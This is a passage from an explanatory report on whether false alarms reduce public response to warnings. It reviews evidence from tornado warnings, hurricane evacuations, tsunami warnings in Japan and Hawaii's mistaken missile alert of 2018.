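This doesn't settle the disagreement between the surveys, because the sample was small, could not include anyone who had died, and had no comparison group with fewer false alarms. But it does reveal a weakness in Simmons and Sutter's analysis, which adjusted for the share of mobile homes in a county but not for whether their residents could reach a shelter. If shelters are scarcer in places with many false alarms, some of the deaths linked to false alarms may have been caused by the lack of shelter instead.

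False alarms probably make some people less likely to respond to tornado warnings, and they may cost lives. But the effect is uncertain and probably smaller than the 2009 estimates suggest. The casualty study, Ripberger's survey and Trainor's survey all support an effect despite measuring different things, which strengthens the case somewhat. But Lim's larger survey found no effect of the official false-alarm ratio on behaviour, and Demuth and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Lindell and others that found no effect of false alarms on people's intentions to shelter.

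### Fewer false alarms or fewer misses

Even if false alarms lead to deaths, issuing fewer warnings might not save lives, because forecasters would miss more tornadoes. When NOAA missed its false alarm target in 2005, it said that better detection brought more false alarms with the technology it had. It added that emergency managers and the media considered more false alarms "tolerable" in return for earlier and more accurate warnings.

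Brooks and Correia found that the false alarm ratio, the detection rate and the lead time all fell in 2012, which suggests that forecasters had begun to require stronger evidence before issuing a warning. The share of tornadoes with a warning before touchdown fell from 70% in 2011 to 50% in 2016. The average lead time for tornadoes with advance warning was 18.8 minutes from 1986 to 2011 and 15.6 minutes from 2012 to 2016.

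Simmons defended the shift in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* (2017), saying there was merit in reducing false alarms. His own earlier research gives this only limited support. In 2009, he and Sutter found that false alarms and lead times had effects of about the same size on casualties. They concluded that the weather service could not reduce casualties by accepting more misses in return for fewer false alarms, or the reverse. It would need better radar or better methods to do that.

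The tradeoff may have been better than that average suggests, because advance warnings after 2011 dropped most for weak tornadoes, which rarely kill anyone. Yearly death counts are unlikely to show whether the tradeoff saved lives, because a few tornadoes cause most of the deaths. One violent storm in a crowded area could kill more people than several years of fewer false alarms had saved.

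## Near misses and later hurricane evacuation

Unlike tornado warnings, which give people a few minutes to reach shelter, hurricane evacuation orders call for people to leave home for days. Officials must issue them before anyone knows exactly where the storm will come ashore. Many people who obey will return to an undamaged house, and officials worry that they will stay home next time.

### Why orders often precede a miss

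Evacuating a coast takes a long time. Dow and Cutter (2000) report in *South Carolina's Response to Hurricane Floyd* that about half a million South Carolinians took part in the evacuation before Floyd in September 1999, and that driving 100 miles sometimes took more than 15 hours. The state called for a voluntary evacuation at 7 a.m. on a Tuesday and a mandatory one at noon. Floyd came ashore in North Carolina early that Thursday.

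An evacuation order can seem needless to most households even when the forecast is sound. As a simplified example, suppose a storm will devastate 60 miles of coast, and two days ahead forecasters can only place those 60 miles somewhere within a 300-mile stretch. A typical household there has about a one in five chance of being hit. If officials evacuate the whole stretch, four households in five will return to intact homes. Under the cost-loss rule, the order is still worthwhile if leaving costs less than a fifth of the loss it would prevent in a hit. Waiting another day would narrow the stretch but might not leave enough time for everyone to get out by road.

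For the people warned in Florida in 2019, Hurricane Dorian was a near miss rather than a false alarm. *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian* (de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) recounts that forecasters at first expected landfall in the middle of the state's east coast, with a margin of error that covered almost all of Florida. Four days later they expected the storm to turn away but still could not rule out landfall. Hurricane and flood warnings remained in place along the coast throughout, but Dorian never made landfall in Florida.

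### What people learn from a near miss

A family that evacuates and comes home to a dry house might conclude that the forecast was wrong, which would make them doubt the next one. They might instead conclude that the storm nearly hit them, which should make them more careful.

People who have had a near miss might also decide that they are safer than they had thought, whatever their opinion of the forecaster. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) tested this in two experiments. In the first, people with information about an earlier near miss were less likely to buy flood insurance than people without it, both among the general public and among people with a special interest in risk and natural disasters. The second asked about evacuating from a hurricane and varied the probability of damage, and the near miss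 still had a strong effect. In Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, Dillon says that people may acknowledge that chance played a part in a good outcome and still come to see such outcomes as more certain.

People's response to a near miss depends on its details. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) defined near misses as events that could well have ended in disaster but, by chance, did not. In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls a near miss "resilient" if people see it as a disaster they avoided and "vulnerable" if they see it as a disaster that almost happened. A homeowner whose street stayed dry is likely to see a resilient near miss, while one whose neighbour lost a roof is likely to see a vulnerable one. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) reports an experiment in which people who read about a harmless near miss were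 less likely to protect themselves from a hurricane than people who read about a near miss with obvious bad consequences or about none at all. The harmless near miss made them more optimistic in general but did not change their willingness to take risks.

Dillon believes that a near miss changes how dangerous a storm feels without changing how likely people think it is. This differs from the cry-wolf effect because fewer people could evacuate even if they still fully trust the forecaster. Apologizing for the last forecast would not help, and might strengthen the impression that there had been no danger. Telling residents how close the storm came and what it would have done to their street would be more useful.

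These experiments used hypothetical storms, but De Wolf and colleagues studied a real near miss, Hurricane Dorian. They interviewed 871 Floridians as the storm approached and 255 of them again several months later. Average worry about flooding fell from 2.6 to 2.4. Concern about the consequences, the perceived chance of a flood and the expected cost of repairs did not change significantly. Worry would probably fall after any storm had passed, and the study had no comparison group of people Dorian had not threatened. It also did not follow people to the next hurricane. Still, such a small change gives little reason to expect a large drop in evacuation.

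### Bertha and Fran, 1996

The best-known field test of the cry-wolf effect in hurricanes followed two storms about eight weeks apart, Bertha in July 1996 and Fran in September. South Carolina's governor ordered almost identical coastal evacuations for each, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. Less than two weeks after Fran, researchers interviewed people at the entrances of large grocery and discount stores, including 128 in Hilton Head and 143 in Myrtle Beach. Dow (1998) presented the results in an online talk, *Crying Wolf: Repeat Response to Hurricane Evacuation Warnings*.

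In the two South Carolina towns, 42% of respondents left for Bertha, 60% left for Fran, and 76% made the same choice both times. If these percentages all describe the same people, 21% stayed for Bertha but left for Fran, and 3% left for Bertha but stayed for Fran. Only that 3%, or about eight people, behaved as the cry-wolf hypothesis predicts. More than nine in ten of those who left for Bertha left again for Fran.

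When asked whether they would leave for another hurricane, about a third of respondents said yes, 21% said no and 48% said it depended, mainly on the storm's strength and path. Those who said no most often explained that they thought their home was safe. Only a few mentioned the recent misses, though one complained that government leaders had "cried wolf too often". Four in five of those who said no had stayed for both storms, so most of them were not reacting to having evacuated unnecessarily.

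However, Fran was the stronger storm, which makes the comparison less convincing. Bertha's miss could have discouraged some people from evacuating while Fran's strength persuaded a larger number to leave. The survey can rule out only a cry-wolf effect large enough to outweigh the difference between the storms.

When respondents ranked their most reliable sources of information, 15% to 18% named the Weather Channel, a cable television station, and 6% to 8% named the governor's office. None mentioned direct advice from local officials. Dow concluded that officials had lost so much credibility that residents no longer saw their advisories as reliable or personally relevant.

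The survey doesn't show that false alarms caused this. Nobody had asked the same questions before Bertha, and someone who ranks the Weather Channel first may still trust the governor. Respondents who evacuated also said the governor's order had influenced them about as much as media reports had, so an order can affect people's decisions even if they look elsewhere for the facts.

If officials did lose credibility, the Weather Channel may have kept that from reducing evacuation, because residents could see the storm's position and strength and judge the order for themselves. Manzey's students made similar checks in the simulated chemical plant, and a hurricane allows days for them. The finding is therefore reassuring only for warnings that people have the time and means to check.

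### Floyd and a repeatedly warned panel

Dow and Cutter later followed a group of residents through more storms. In 1998, after Hurricane Bonnie, they interviewed people in Horry County, which includes Myrtle Beach, and 223 agreed to take part in later surveys. After Floyd in 1999, 123 returned a questionnaire. Most had received evacuation advice at least five times in their lives, and 19% had received it more than ten times.

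| Storm | Highest wind speed (mph) | Strength at landfall | Share of panel that left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertha, July 1996 | 115 | Category 2 | 38% |
| Fran, September 1996 | 121 | Category 3 | 46% |
| Bonnie, August 1998 | 115 | Category 2–3 | 44% |
| Dennis, September 1999 | 104 | Tropical storm | 17% |
| Floyd, September 1999 | 155 | Category 2 | 84% |
| Irene, October 1999 | 109 | Tropical storm | 7% |

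The evacuation percentages largely followed the storms' highest wind speeds. They should have fallen over time if each miss had made people less willing to leave. The panel's highest rate came after several near misses, and its lowest came a month later, for a much weaker storm. Among those who explained why they had evacuated for Floyd, 37% named the storm's severity as the main reason and 16% named the governor's advice or order.

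The 84% overstates how many people left, because residents who agree to repeated surveys about hurricanes probably take hurricanes more seriously than their neighbours do. Dow and Cutter also surveyed 536 randomly chosen households along the coast by telephone, and 62% of those in Horry County had left. That was close to the coast-wide average of 64%, so residents of a county with many recent near misses left at about the same rate as others on the coast. But Horry County residents also had more reason to leave, because the chance of a landfall nearby grew as Floyd approached.

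Some people did trust the warnings less because of past misses. Of the 15 panel members who explained why they had stayed for Floyd, four gave past experience as the main reason. About 27% of the panel thought the governor overestimated hurricane risks, but the same share thought the Weather Channel did. Since 84% of the panel evacuated for Floyd, at least some of these critics must have left too. In both surveys, more than 80% of respondents said afterwards that evacuation had been the right response, given what people knew before landfall.

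### Earlier needless evacuation in the pooled studies

Researchers have since combined dozens of evacuation surveys. Huang (2014), in *Households' Evacuation Decision in Response to Hurricanes Katrina and Rita*, converted their results into correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. These are his averages for some of the factors in studies of real hurricanes:

| Factor | Studies | Average correlation with leaving | 95% confidence interval |
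|---|---|---|---|
| Official warning | 16 | 0.36 | 0.31 to 0.42 |
| Seeing others leave | 8 | 0.32 | 0.24 to 0.40 |
| Living in a risk area | 18 | 0.17 | 0.09 to 0.24 |
| Owning one's home | 24 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Earlier unnecessary evacuation | 5 | −0.06 | −0.15 to 0.04 |

If half of all households evacuate and half have previously evacuated unnecessarily, a correlation of −0.06 would mean that 47% of households with that experience leave, compared with 53% of the others. At the same overall evacuation rate, if half the households had received an official warning, a correlation of 0.36 would mean that 68% of warned households leave, compared with 32% of the rest.

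The average correlation between earlier unnecessary evacuation and later evacuation is not clearly different from zero, but the studies disagree. Four of the five found that people who had evacuated needlessly were significantly less likely to evacuate again. The fifth must have found a positive correlation, since the correlations ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. Five studies is also fewer than the six Huang considered the minimum for a meaningful conclusion.

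The comparison may hide part of any effect, because people who evacuated unnecessarily had already shown they were willing to leave. Most of Dow's respondents made the same choice twice, so we would expect former evacuees to leave more often than others. If they leave at the same rate, the unnecessary trip may have discouraged some of them. A fairer test would compare them with people who also left but whose homes the storm hit.

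*Who Leaves and Who Stays?* (Huang, Lindell and Prater, 2016) is a larger version of the analysis, covering 38 studies of real hurricanes and 11 of hypothetical ones. Official warnings, living in a mobile home and living in a risk area all had consistent effects on evacuation. Mensour (2024), in *Factors that influence an individual's decision to evacuate before a hurricane*, summarises the article as finding that an earlier unnecessary evacuation did not influence later decisions, and says this should allay concerns about false alarms. The dissertation's figures support a weaker conclusion. Any effect is probably much smaller than that of an official warning, but four significant negative results out of five are too many to dismiss.

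A later meta-analysis, *Factors Associated with Hurricane Evacuation* (2021), pooled 36 studies and found that evacuation was significantly associated with mobile-home residence, perceived risk, female sex and Hispanic ethnicity. Official orders were not among these factors, although they had the largest average in Huang's table. Orders may well matter more in some places and storms than in others. Both analyses link living in a mobile home to evacuation, and mobile-home residents have an obvious reason to leave regardless of how the last storm turned out.

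### What phone locations can add

Nearly all this evidence relies on people's accounts of what they did, sometimes given years later. Horry County residents, for example, described their choices for Bertha and Fran two years after the storms. Jiang and Zhao (2026) note that surveys are prone to recall bias and used location data from mobile devices to study evacuation from Hurricane Ian. The Florida Division of Emergency Management (2021) compared evacuation rates from phone data with the assumptions in its 2008 plans.

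Phone data support a survey finding that people respond to the storm as well as to the evacuation order. University of Virginia researchers studied 25 storms between 2014 and 2022. They found that 20% to 30% of the people in their database evacuated for Hurricane Dorian, and that many groups left before officials had ordered anyone to leave (WVTF, *UVA hopes to improve hurricane evacuation orders*, 2024). In Dow and Cutter's telephone survey after Hurricane Floyd, only 5% of evacuees said they had left the day before the first advisory. The storms and orders differed, so the difference doesn't show that either source is wrong.

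None of these studies isolates the effect of an earlier false alarm. Some phone studies follow people through more than one storm, but they were designed to answer other questions. A team led by Elisa Long used data from 2.7 million people in Florida and Texas to test whether political scepticism about hurricane warnings affected evacuation in 2016 and 2017, according to Popular Science's *Political rhetoric may impact your hurricane preparedness*. Researchers cited by the Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health compared people's movements during Helene and Milton, which struck 13 days apart in 2024. Helene killed an estimated 219 people, so the response to Milton is weak evidence of how people would react after a miss.

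Phone records could provide a better test. Researchers could take two similar neighbourhoods that a storm had missed, only one of which had been ordered to evacuate, and compare how many people left each before the next storm. They would have to track the same phones through both storms. Even then, the records would not explain why people stayed.

### The cost of leaving for nothing

People who evacuate for a hurricane that misses them might stay next time because they no longer believe the forecast, or because leaving was miserable. An evacuation can mean paying for fuel and a motel, losing wages and spending a day in traffic. Suppose a household expects leaving to cost $500 and to prevent a loss it values at $10,000. By the cost-loss rule, it should leave if the chance of that loss is above 5%. If the trip actually costs $1,500 and the household expects the same next time, the threshold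 rises to 15%. If the chance is 10% in both storms, the household would leave for the first and stay for the second, even though it trusts the forecasts as much as before.

This would also occur after a justified evacuation, although to an outside observer it looks just like the cry-wolf effect. Better forecasts would help only by sparing people some of the trips. Officials could make each trip easier by improving traffic flow or helping people find shelter closer to home. After Floyd, 56% of the evacuees in the telephone survey had left South Carolina, many going farther than safety required, and about a quarter of evacuating households had taken two or more cars. The governor apologised for the traffic, and by the following June the state had a plan to reverse the inbound lanes of the main highway from Charleston.

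Evidence that expected expense and traffic keep people at home is mixed. In Huang's pooled results, neither was clearly related to leaving, though only two studies covered expenses and four covered traffic. People who intend to leave may also think more about the traffic, which would hide a deterrent effect. In Huang's own surveys after Katrina and Rita, expected wind damage and expected obstacles to evacuation were the two most direct influences on the decision. In the telephone survey after Floyd, fewer than 5% of those who had stayed gave traffic as their main reason, but that was before most of them had heard how bad it was.

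Evacuations can also kill people. In September 2005, a month after Hurricane Katrina killed 1,833 people, Hurricane Rita threatened the Texas coast. About 2.5 million people fled the Houston area, but Rita came ashore farther east. Around 100 people died in the evacuation, including 23 nursing-home residents whose bus caught fire, while the storm's wind and water directly killed fewer than ten.

These approximate figures imply one death for every 25,000 evacuees. The risk of drowning in a major hurricane could easily be higher than that for someone on a low-lying island, who would still be safer leaving, but it could be much lower for someone well inland in a sturdy house. Huang notes that people leaving inland areas can block the roads for those escaping the coast, a problem known as shadow evacuation. An inland resident who remembers Rita and stays home next time may therefore be making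 a sound decision that also helps people on the coast get out.

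## Tsunami warnings that overstate the wave

A tsunami may reach the nearest coast half an hour after the earthquake that causes it, so forecasters have to issue the first warning before anyone has measured a wave. The wave that arrives is often much smaller than forecast. Japan's Pacific coast has had many warnings that overstated the wave, but the forecast in March 2011 was far too low, and more than 18,000 people died or went missing.

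### From the earthquake to the forecast

A tsunami usually starts when an undersea earthquake moves the seabed and the water above it. *Interviewing insights regarding the fatalities inflicted by the 2011 Great East Japan Earthquake* (Ando, Ishida and colleagues, 2013) describes how the Japan Meteorological Agency forecast tsunamis at that time. Within three minutes, the agency estimated the earthquake's magnitude from the first seismic waves to reach nearby stations and issued a warning with expected wave heights. Within 15 minutes, it could revise the warning using instruments that record a wider range of vibrations.

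Forecasters later correct their estimates with measurements from the sea. A pressure sensor on the deep seabed responds to the weight of the water above it, so it can detect a passing tsunami far from land. Forecasters compare the reading with precomputed models and adjust the forecast as the wave passes more sensors (Dengler, 2025, *A closer look at the Kamchatka tsunami*). Tide gauges then measure the wave at the coast, though the shape of a bay can distort their readings.

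UNESCO's *29 July 2025 M8.8 Kamchatka Earthquake and Tsunami* (2025) gives the timing of the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center's messages about a huge earthquake off Russia's Pacific coast. The center serves countries around the ocean.

| Minutes after the earthquake | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 | First message, from seismic data alone: magnitude 8.0, possible danger within 300 km |
| 35 | Wave peaks at 0.85 m at the nearest deep-ocean sensor, which fits a magnitude of 8.7 |
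| 51 | Second message: magnitude 8.7, wave forecasts for the northwest Pacific |
| About 90 | Readings from three sensors complete a model of the tsunami's source |
| 102 | Third message: wave forecasts for the whole Pacific |

### Why first forecasts are too high or too low

The first magnitude estimate is often too low for the largest earthquakes, partly because a very long fault takes minutes to break. The Kamchatka fault released energy fastest two minutes after it began to slip, and it continued for about two minutes more. An estimate of 8.0 put the earthquake's energy at only about a sixteenth of its real value, because each whole step in magnitude represents about 32 times as much energy.

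Tsunami height forecasts based on an earthquake's magnitude are often too high. Two earthquakes of the same magnitude can displace very different amounts of water. Most of the slip in the Kamchatka earthquake was 20 to 45 km down, with little near the seabed, and UNESCO considers this a likely reason the tsunami was smaller than others from comparable earthquakes. Forecasters who know only the magnitude and location can't tell how deep the slip was. Interaksyon's *Tsunami warnings are triggering mass evacuations across the Pacific* (2025) explains that they used to rely on simple tables, which assumed the worst case and gave a fixed alert level for each earthquake size and location. They still prefer to overestimate, because a late evacuation order can cause panic and chaos.

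A forecast of 3 m followed by a wave of 50 cm is a false alarm about the height, but not about the tsunami.

In 1986, after an earthquake off the Aleutian Islands, officials in Hawaii ordered a major evacuation that gridlocked the roads, halted businesses and cost the state an estimated 63 million Australian dollars. The tsunami arrived on time but flooded nothing. The following year, the United States launched its programme of deep-ocean sensors, which let forecasters check whether an earthquake has produced a dangerous wave before it reaches a distant coast. Interaksyon credits such measurements with significantly fewer false alarms, but gives no figures.

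The sensors have not ended large evacuations for small waves. *Chile-Earthquake Tsunamis Smaller Than Expected* (Lovett, 2010) reports that Hawaii carried out another in 2010 for a tsunami from Chile that measured about a metre there. The sensors also help distant coasts more than near ones. The Kamchatka tsunami took about six hours to reach Hawaii, so forecasters had a good model of it more than four hours before it arrived. A town beside the fault may have only 30 minutes between the earthquake and the first wave.

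### Japan before March 2011

The 2010 tsunami from Chile also crossed to Japan, where the Meteorological Agency issued warnings for the whole Pacific coast on 28 February. The waves reached only 1.2 m. Kanai and Katada (2011) surveyed residents for *Social Correspondences to Urge Residents to Evacuate at Tsunami Arrival* and found that few had evacuated. Most of those who did went home soon after the forecast arrival time, because no wave had come or the first was smaller than forecast.

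Ando and colleagues count 15 tsunami warnings or lesser alerts in Japan in the four years before March 2011, most of them followed by small or negligible waves. These might have made people slow to leave in 2011. But people were already responding poorly in February 2010, so that year's overstated forecast can't explain all of the delay.

### The low forecast of 11 March

The earthquake struck at 2:46 p.m. Three minutes later the agency estimated its magnitude at 7.9 (it was 9.0) and forecast waves of 3 m in Iwate and Fukushima prefectures and 6 m in Miyagi. It issued updates at 3:14 and 3:30, but most residents never received them. Waves of 10 to 20 m struck most of the towns that Ando's team studied between about 3:20 and 3:35.

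Better information existed. At 2:55 a pressure gauge on the seabed registered a wave of 2 m, and at 3:00 one of 5.2 m. Waves grow as the water becomes shallower. Under Green's law, a wave of height H₁ in water of depth d₁ reaches a height H₂ in water of depth d₂ given by

H₂ / H₁ = (d₁ / d₂)^(1/4).

A wave becomes six times higher when the water becomes about 1,300 times shallower. Ando and colleagues use this factor to convert the two readings into waves of about 12 m and 30 m at the coast, arriving around 3:20. The agency treated the gauges as a secondary source and did not use them until its 3:30 warning. In the bays where most of the interviewees lived, safe ground was a 5 to 20 minute walk away, so a forecast based on the gauges could have saved lives. However, power cuts would have kept it from many people.

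### What the survivors said

Ando's team interviewed 150 survivors in six cities in April and June 2011. Of the 103 who had not left immediately, 47 said they had delayed because they expected a small wave, and 40 said they had been checking on family or neighbours. Altogether, 52 people gave one or two reasons for thinking the tsunami would be small or would hardly affect them.

| Reason for expecting little danger | People | Share of the 52 |
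|---|---|---|
| Experience of the 1960 tsunami from Chile | 27 | 52% |
| Repeated earlier warnings | 22 | 42% |
| Nearby breakwaters | 17 | 33% |
| The warning issued that day | 4 | 8% |
| Another tsunami | 4 | 8% |

By their own account, 22 of the 150 interviewees (15%) had found earlier warnings reassuring. This is direct evidence of a cry-wolf effect in a real disaster, but the percentage is a poor guide to how common the effect was. The researchers did not choose a representative sample, and they sorted free conversations into categories afterwards. They also could not interview the dead, who may have included many of the people most misled by earlier warnings.

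The most common reason was experience of a real tsunami, not a false alarm. The 1960 tsunami killed 110 people on this coast, but some survivors remembered the sea rising slowly, like water filling a swimming pool, and wrongly expected later tsunamis to do the same.

Only four people blamed that day's warning, but this count may understate how much its low forecast mattered compared with the earlier high ones. Of the interviewees, 42% had received no warning information, so the forecast could not have reassured them directly. It may also have influenced some of the other answers, because a breakwater looks adequate against a 3 m wave. The president of an ironworks in Kamaishi heard the 3 m forecast, trusted the breakwater at the mouth of the bay and sent his employees home. The tsunami there reached 10 m. Giancarlos Troncoso Parady, who worked with colleagues to analyse a survey of 6,600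 residents, told the journalist Carolyn Crist that seawalls might give people more time to escape but might also make them leave later.

Thirty interviewees said they would have left immediately if the first warning had forecast 10 to 15 m. This is easy to say in hindsight, but it is plausible and doesn't conflict with the answers about earlier warnings. A resident who had learned that waves usually reach a third of the forecast height would have heard "3 m", expected 1 m and stayed at home. If the forecast had been 15 m, she would have expected 5 m and left. If earlier warnings had not overstated the wave, she would have expected 3 m and might also have left. If either change would have been enough, her delay had no single cause for her to remember.

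A comparison of two districts of Rikuzen-Takada relies less on memory. The agency issues tsunami warnings for the Iwate coast as a whole, so both districts had received the same overstated forecasts. The sea is visible from everywhere in Hirota, and 16 of the 20 people interviewed there had run uphill as soon as the strong shaking ended. About 1.9% of Hirota's residents died. In Takada, where breakwaters and buildings hid the sea, about 16% died, partly because the tsunami destroyed official shelters on low ground. Years of overstated warnings did not stop people in Hirota from running. Almost all the interviewees had felt the strongest and longest shaking of their lives, a warning that did not depend on the agency's credibility.

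### Kamchatka, July 2025

The Kamchatka earthquake struck on the morning of 30 July, Japan time. The agency issued a tsunami advisory, its lowest alert, at 8:37 a.m. At 9:40 it raised this to a warning of waves up to 3 m for the Pacific coast from Hokkaido to Wakayama. Authorities told more than two million people to evacuate. The waves exceeded 60 cm at many places in northern Japan, where the warning stayed in force until after 6:30 p.m. (Cabinet Office paper on the evacuation, 2025).

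The forecasters had been right to worry about other places. The tsunami ran up to 19 m on an island in the northern Kurils and reached 1.74 m on Maui, in Hawaii. The highest waves struck places where hardly anyone lives, and the tsunami killed nobody. Ten countries told UNESCO that they had evacuated people, and Chile moved hundreds of thousands. Officials in the Solomon Islands described their forecast of 1 to 3 m as a false alarm.

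Dengler reports that one woman in Japan died when her car went over a cliff on the way to higher ground. Ten people in Hokkaido were hurt while evacuating, and another 11 suffered heat exhaustion. If a fifth of those told to leave did so, one of about 400,000 evacuees died, a far lower death rate than in the Hurricane Rita evacuation.

### Who left, who stayed and who went home early

Three surveys measured the response to the warning in different parts of the warned area. Hasegawa and Takabatake questioned residents of Shingu, a city 2,800 km from the earthquake, for *Evacuation Behavior in the Absence of Ground Shaking* (2026). Ohtomo and Kimura's *Behavioral decision-making processes in tsunami evacuation following the Kamchatka Peninsula earthquake* covered the wider area under warning. Miyagi, one of the prefectures that the 2011 tsunami devastated, published the *Survey on Tsunami Evacuation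 and Disaster Awareness* (2025).

| Survey | Respondents | Share who evacuated |
|---|---|---|
| Shingu | 283 residents, mostly of coastal districts | 18% |
| Wider warned area | 1,155 people within 4 km of the sea | 17% |
| Miyagi | 4,183 app users in coastal municipalities | 25.5% |

Disbelief was not the main reason so few people evacuated. In Miyagi, 78% expected a tsunami, three times the share who left. Among those who stayed, 61.5% said the evacuation order did not cover them and 31% thought their home was safe. Many were probably right, since all three surveys included people on ground that a 3 m wave would not reach. In Shingu, 31% of those who believed they were inside the mapped flood zone evacuated, compared with 11% of those who believed they were outside it.

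People in Shingu felt no marked shaking, so they depended on what officials told them. Of the 52 who left, 81% did so because of an advisory, a warning or an evacuation order. Those who stayed did so mainly because they thought they were safe where they were (54%) or had to work (24%). About a fifth of those who stayed inside the flood zone said they put gathering information first.

Ohtomo and Kimura found something closer to a cry-wolf effect. Many of those who took no action said it would "probably be fine this time". The researchers attributed this to optimism, but earlier warnings that came to nothing could also make people think this.

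Kawamura, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Resident Evacuation and Municipal Response Following the Issuance of a Tsunami Warning*, mapped residents' movements in Kushiro, Hokkaido, and found that they had fled far beyond the areas the forecast tsunami could flood. The city needed more evacuation centres than it had planned for, so the overstated warnings of earlier years had not made everyone indifferent.

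Some evacuees in Shingu returned on their own judgement, as many had in 2010. Thirty-seven per cent went home because they thought the tsunami would no longer come, and 13% because people around them had stopped evacuating. An overstated forecast encourages people to return too early, because a small first wave makes the forecast seem wrong. But the first wave is often not the largest. In a later tsunami, in December 2025, the Japan Meteorological Agency recorded the first wave at Hakodate at 12:15 a.m. and the highest, at only 18 cm, at 5:12 a.m. The highest wave of a dangerous tsunami can also arrive after the first.

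### The same coast warned again

Northern Japan soon had more warnings, and many of the same communities had to decide again whether to leave. On 8 December 2025, a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Aomori led to a warning of tsunami waves up to 3 m high for Aomori, Iwate and part of Hokkaido. The highest wave was 64 cm, at the port of Kuji, according to the agency's report on the December earthquakes. On 20 April 2026, a magnitude 7.4 earthquake off Iwate led to another warning of waves up to 3 m for the same three prefectures, and again no high wave came. By then, parts of this coast had had three warnings in nine months.

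The Cabinet Office's *Resident Survey on the Earthquake off Sanriku, Iwate* (2026), conducted a few weeks after the April warning, covered whether people evacuated and what they thought of the warning. Among the 464 who had been inside a mapped flood zone, 26% evacuated, as did 40% of those who had received an evacuation order.

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| I am glad there was no serious damage | 91% |
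| No high wave came, but that couldn't be helped | 76% |
| People should evacuate next time too | 68% |
| The waves are only tens of centimetres every time, so I don't want to evacuate | 34% |
| Television and radio exaggerate | 30% |
| I don't want to evacuate next time | 20% |
| The information is not very accurate | 19% |

A third of these residents, all of whom had been in a flood zone, agreed with a statement very close to the cry-wolf hypothesis. Only 19% thought the information was inaccurate, so some of the reluctant residents must accept the forecasts but have concluded that such waves are harmless. Kanai and Katada had recommended teaching residents to be glad when a tsunami does not arrive after a warning. By 2026 nearly all of them were glad, but three-quarters had still stayed where they were.

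The most common reason for staying, given by 37% of those who stayed, was that the forecast wave was low. Another 35% thought the tsunami would not reach them, and 23% said the agency had issued an ordinary warning, not a major one. People who reason this way treat the forecast as if it were a measurement. The highest forecast in April was 3 m, the same height the agency first gave for Iwate in 2011, before waves several times higher arrived. Residents who stay because the forecast is 3 m are unprotected if it turns out to be too low.

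It is harder to tell whether evacuation fell from one warning to the next, because the Cabinet Office planned a survey after each of the three with new respondents in different places. According to the plans on the government statistics site e-Stat, the Kamchatka survey covers people in flood zones in Hokkaido, Miyagi, Kanagawa and Shizuoka, while the December survey covers seven prefectures and is not limited to flood zones. The April rate of 26% is close to Miyagi's 25.5% for July, but people had different reasons to leave. In April, 40% of evacuees said the strong shaking had made them feel in danger, whereas much of the coast had no such shaking in July. The share of people who leave because of a warning alone could therefore have fallen even though the overall rates are similar.

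## Missile alerts to the public in Hawaii and Ukraine

On 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning of a missile attack because an emergency worker had mistaken a drill for a real attack. Unlike a mistaken tsunami forecast, which follows a real earthquake, the alert was not prompted by any real event. Ukraine has had thousands of alerts about real attacks since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, but most people who hear one are not harmed.

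### A drill that became an alert

North Korea had tested several long-range missiles in the year before Hawaii's false missile alert, and the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency was practising for an attack. Its drill began with a mock call from the military's US Pacific Command and ended with a test message that only FEMA, the federal emergency agency, was supposed to receive. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) gave the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) first findings on what went wrong.

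The midnight shift supervisor decided to run the drill without notice during the 8:00 a.m. shift change, because a real attack would be hard to handle then. The incoming day supervisor thought the drill was for the outgoing staff, so was not there to oversee it. At 8:05 the midnight supervisor phoned the day shift and played a recording. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but the middle came from the script for a real alert and included the words "this is not a drill".

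Three warning officers heard the call on a speakerphone. The one at the alert terminal later wrote that he had heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise". He picked a live message from a menu that also listed the test messages. The software displayed the same confirmation prompt it used for tests, and he clicked "yes". At 8:07 the agency's system sent this message: "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL."

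The officer refused to speak to the FCC, so Wiley could not rule out that he had known it was a drill and chosen the wrong message by accident. The FCC accepted in its final report that he had meant to send a real alert, according to Murthy, Krishna and colleagues (2019) in *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*.

No sensor had indicated a missile, and Pacific Command knew there had been no launch. The error was in the message, not in the detector or the threshold. By contrast, Hawaii's unnecessary tsunami evacuation in 1986 followed a real earthquake, and some false warnings inside nuclear command began with a sensor.

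The usual trade-off between false alarms and misses hardly applies to Hawaii's false alert, because the agency could have prevented it without becoming any worse at warning of real missiles. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told a Senate committee that requiring a second officer's approval would have been enough, because only one officer had misunderstood. In a real attack, when Hawaii would have about 12 to 15 minutes, this rule would delay the warning by a few seconds.

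### Thirty-eight minutes without a correction

The agency realised its mistake within a minute or two, when the officer's own phone sounded the alert, but it took much longer to tell everyone else.

| Minutes after the alert | What the agency did |
|---|---|
| 2 | Told the governor that the alert was false |
| 3 | Confirmed to Pacific Command that there was no launch |
| 5 | Stopped further transmission of the alert |
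| 6–19 | Contacted county agencies and radio and television stations |
| 13 | Posted on Facebook and Twitter that there was no threat |
| 20 | Met to discuss a second message to phones and broadcasters |
| 23 | Called FEMA |
| 24 | Began to create the correction |
| 38 | Sent the correction |

Cancelling the alert stopped its transmission but did not remove it from people's screens or send them an all-clear. The governor shared the agency's Twitter post 17 minutes after the alert. He said he could not do so sooner because he did not know his password.

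In Wiley's timeline, most of the delay in correcting the false alert came before the call with FEMA, when nobody was preparing a phone message, and after it, when staff took 14 minutes to create and send one. The agency had never considered that it might send a false alert, so it had no template for a correction, and its drill checklist had no step for one. *The Hawaii nuclear alert* (Gissing and Avci, 2018) instead attributes the delay to officials' belief that they needed federal approval to cancel the alert, but in Wiley's timeline, everyone on the call agreed on the type of message within 45 seconds.

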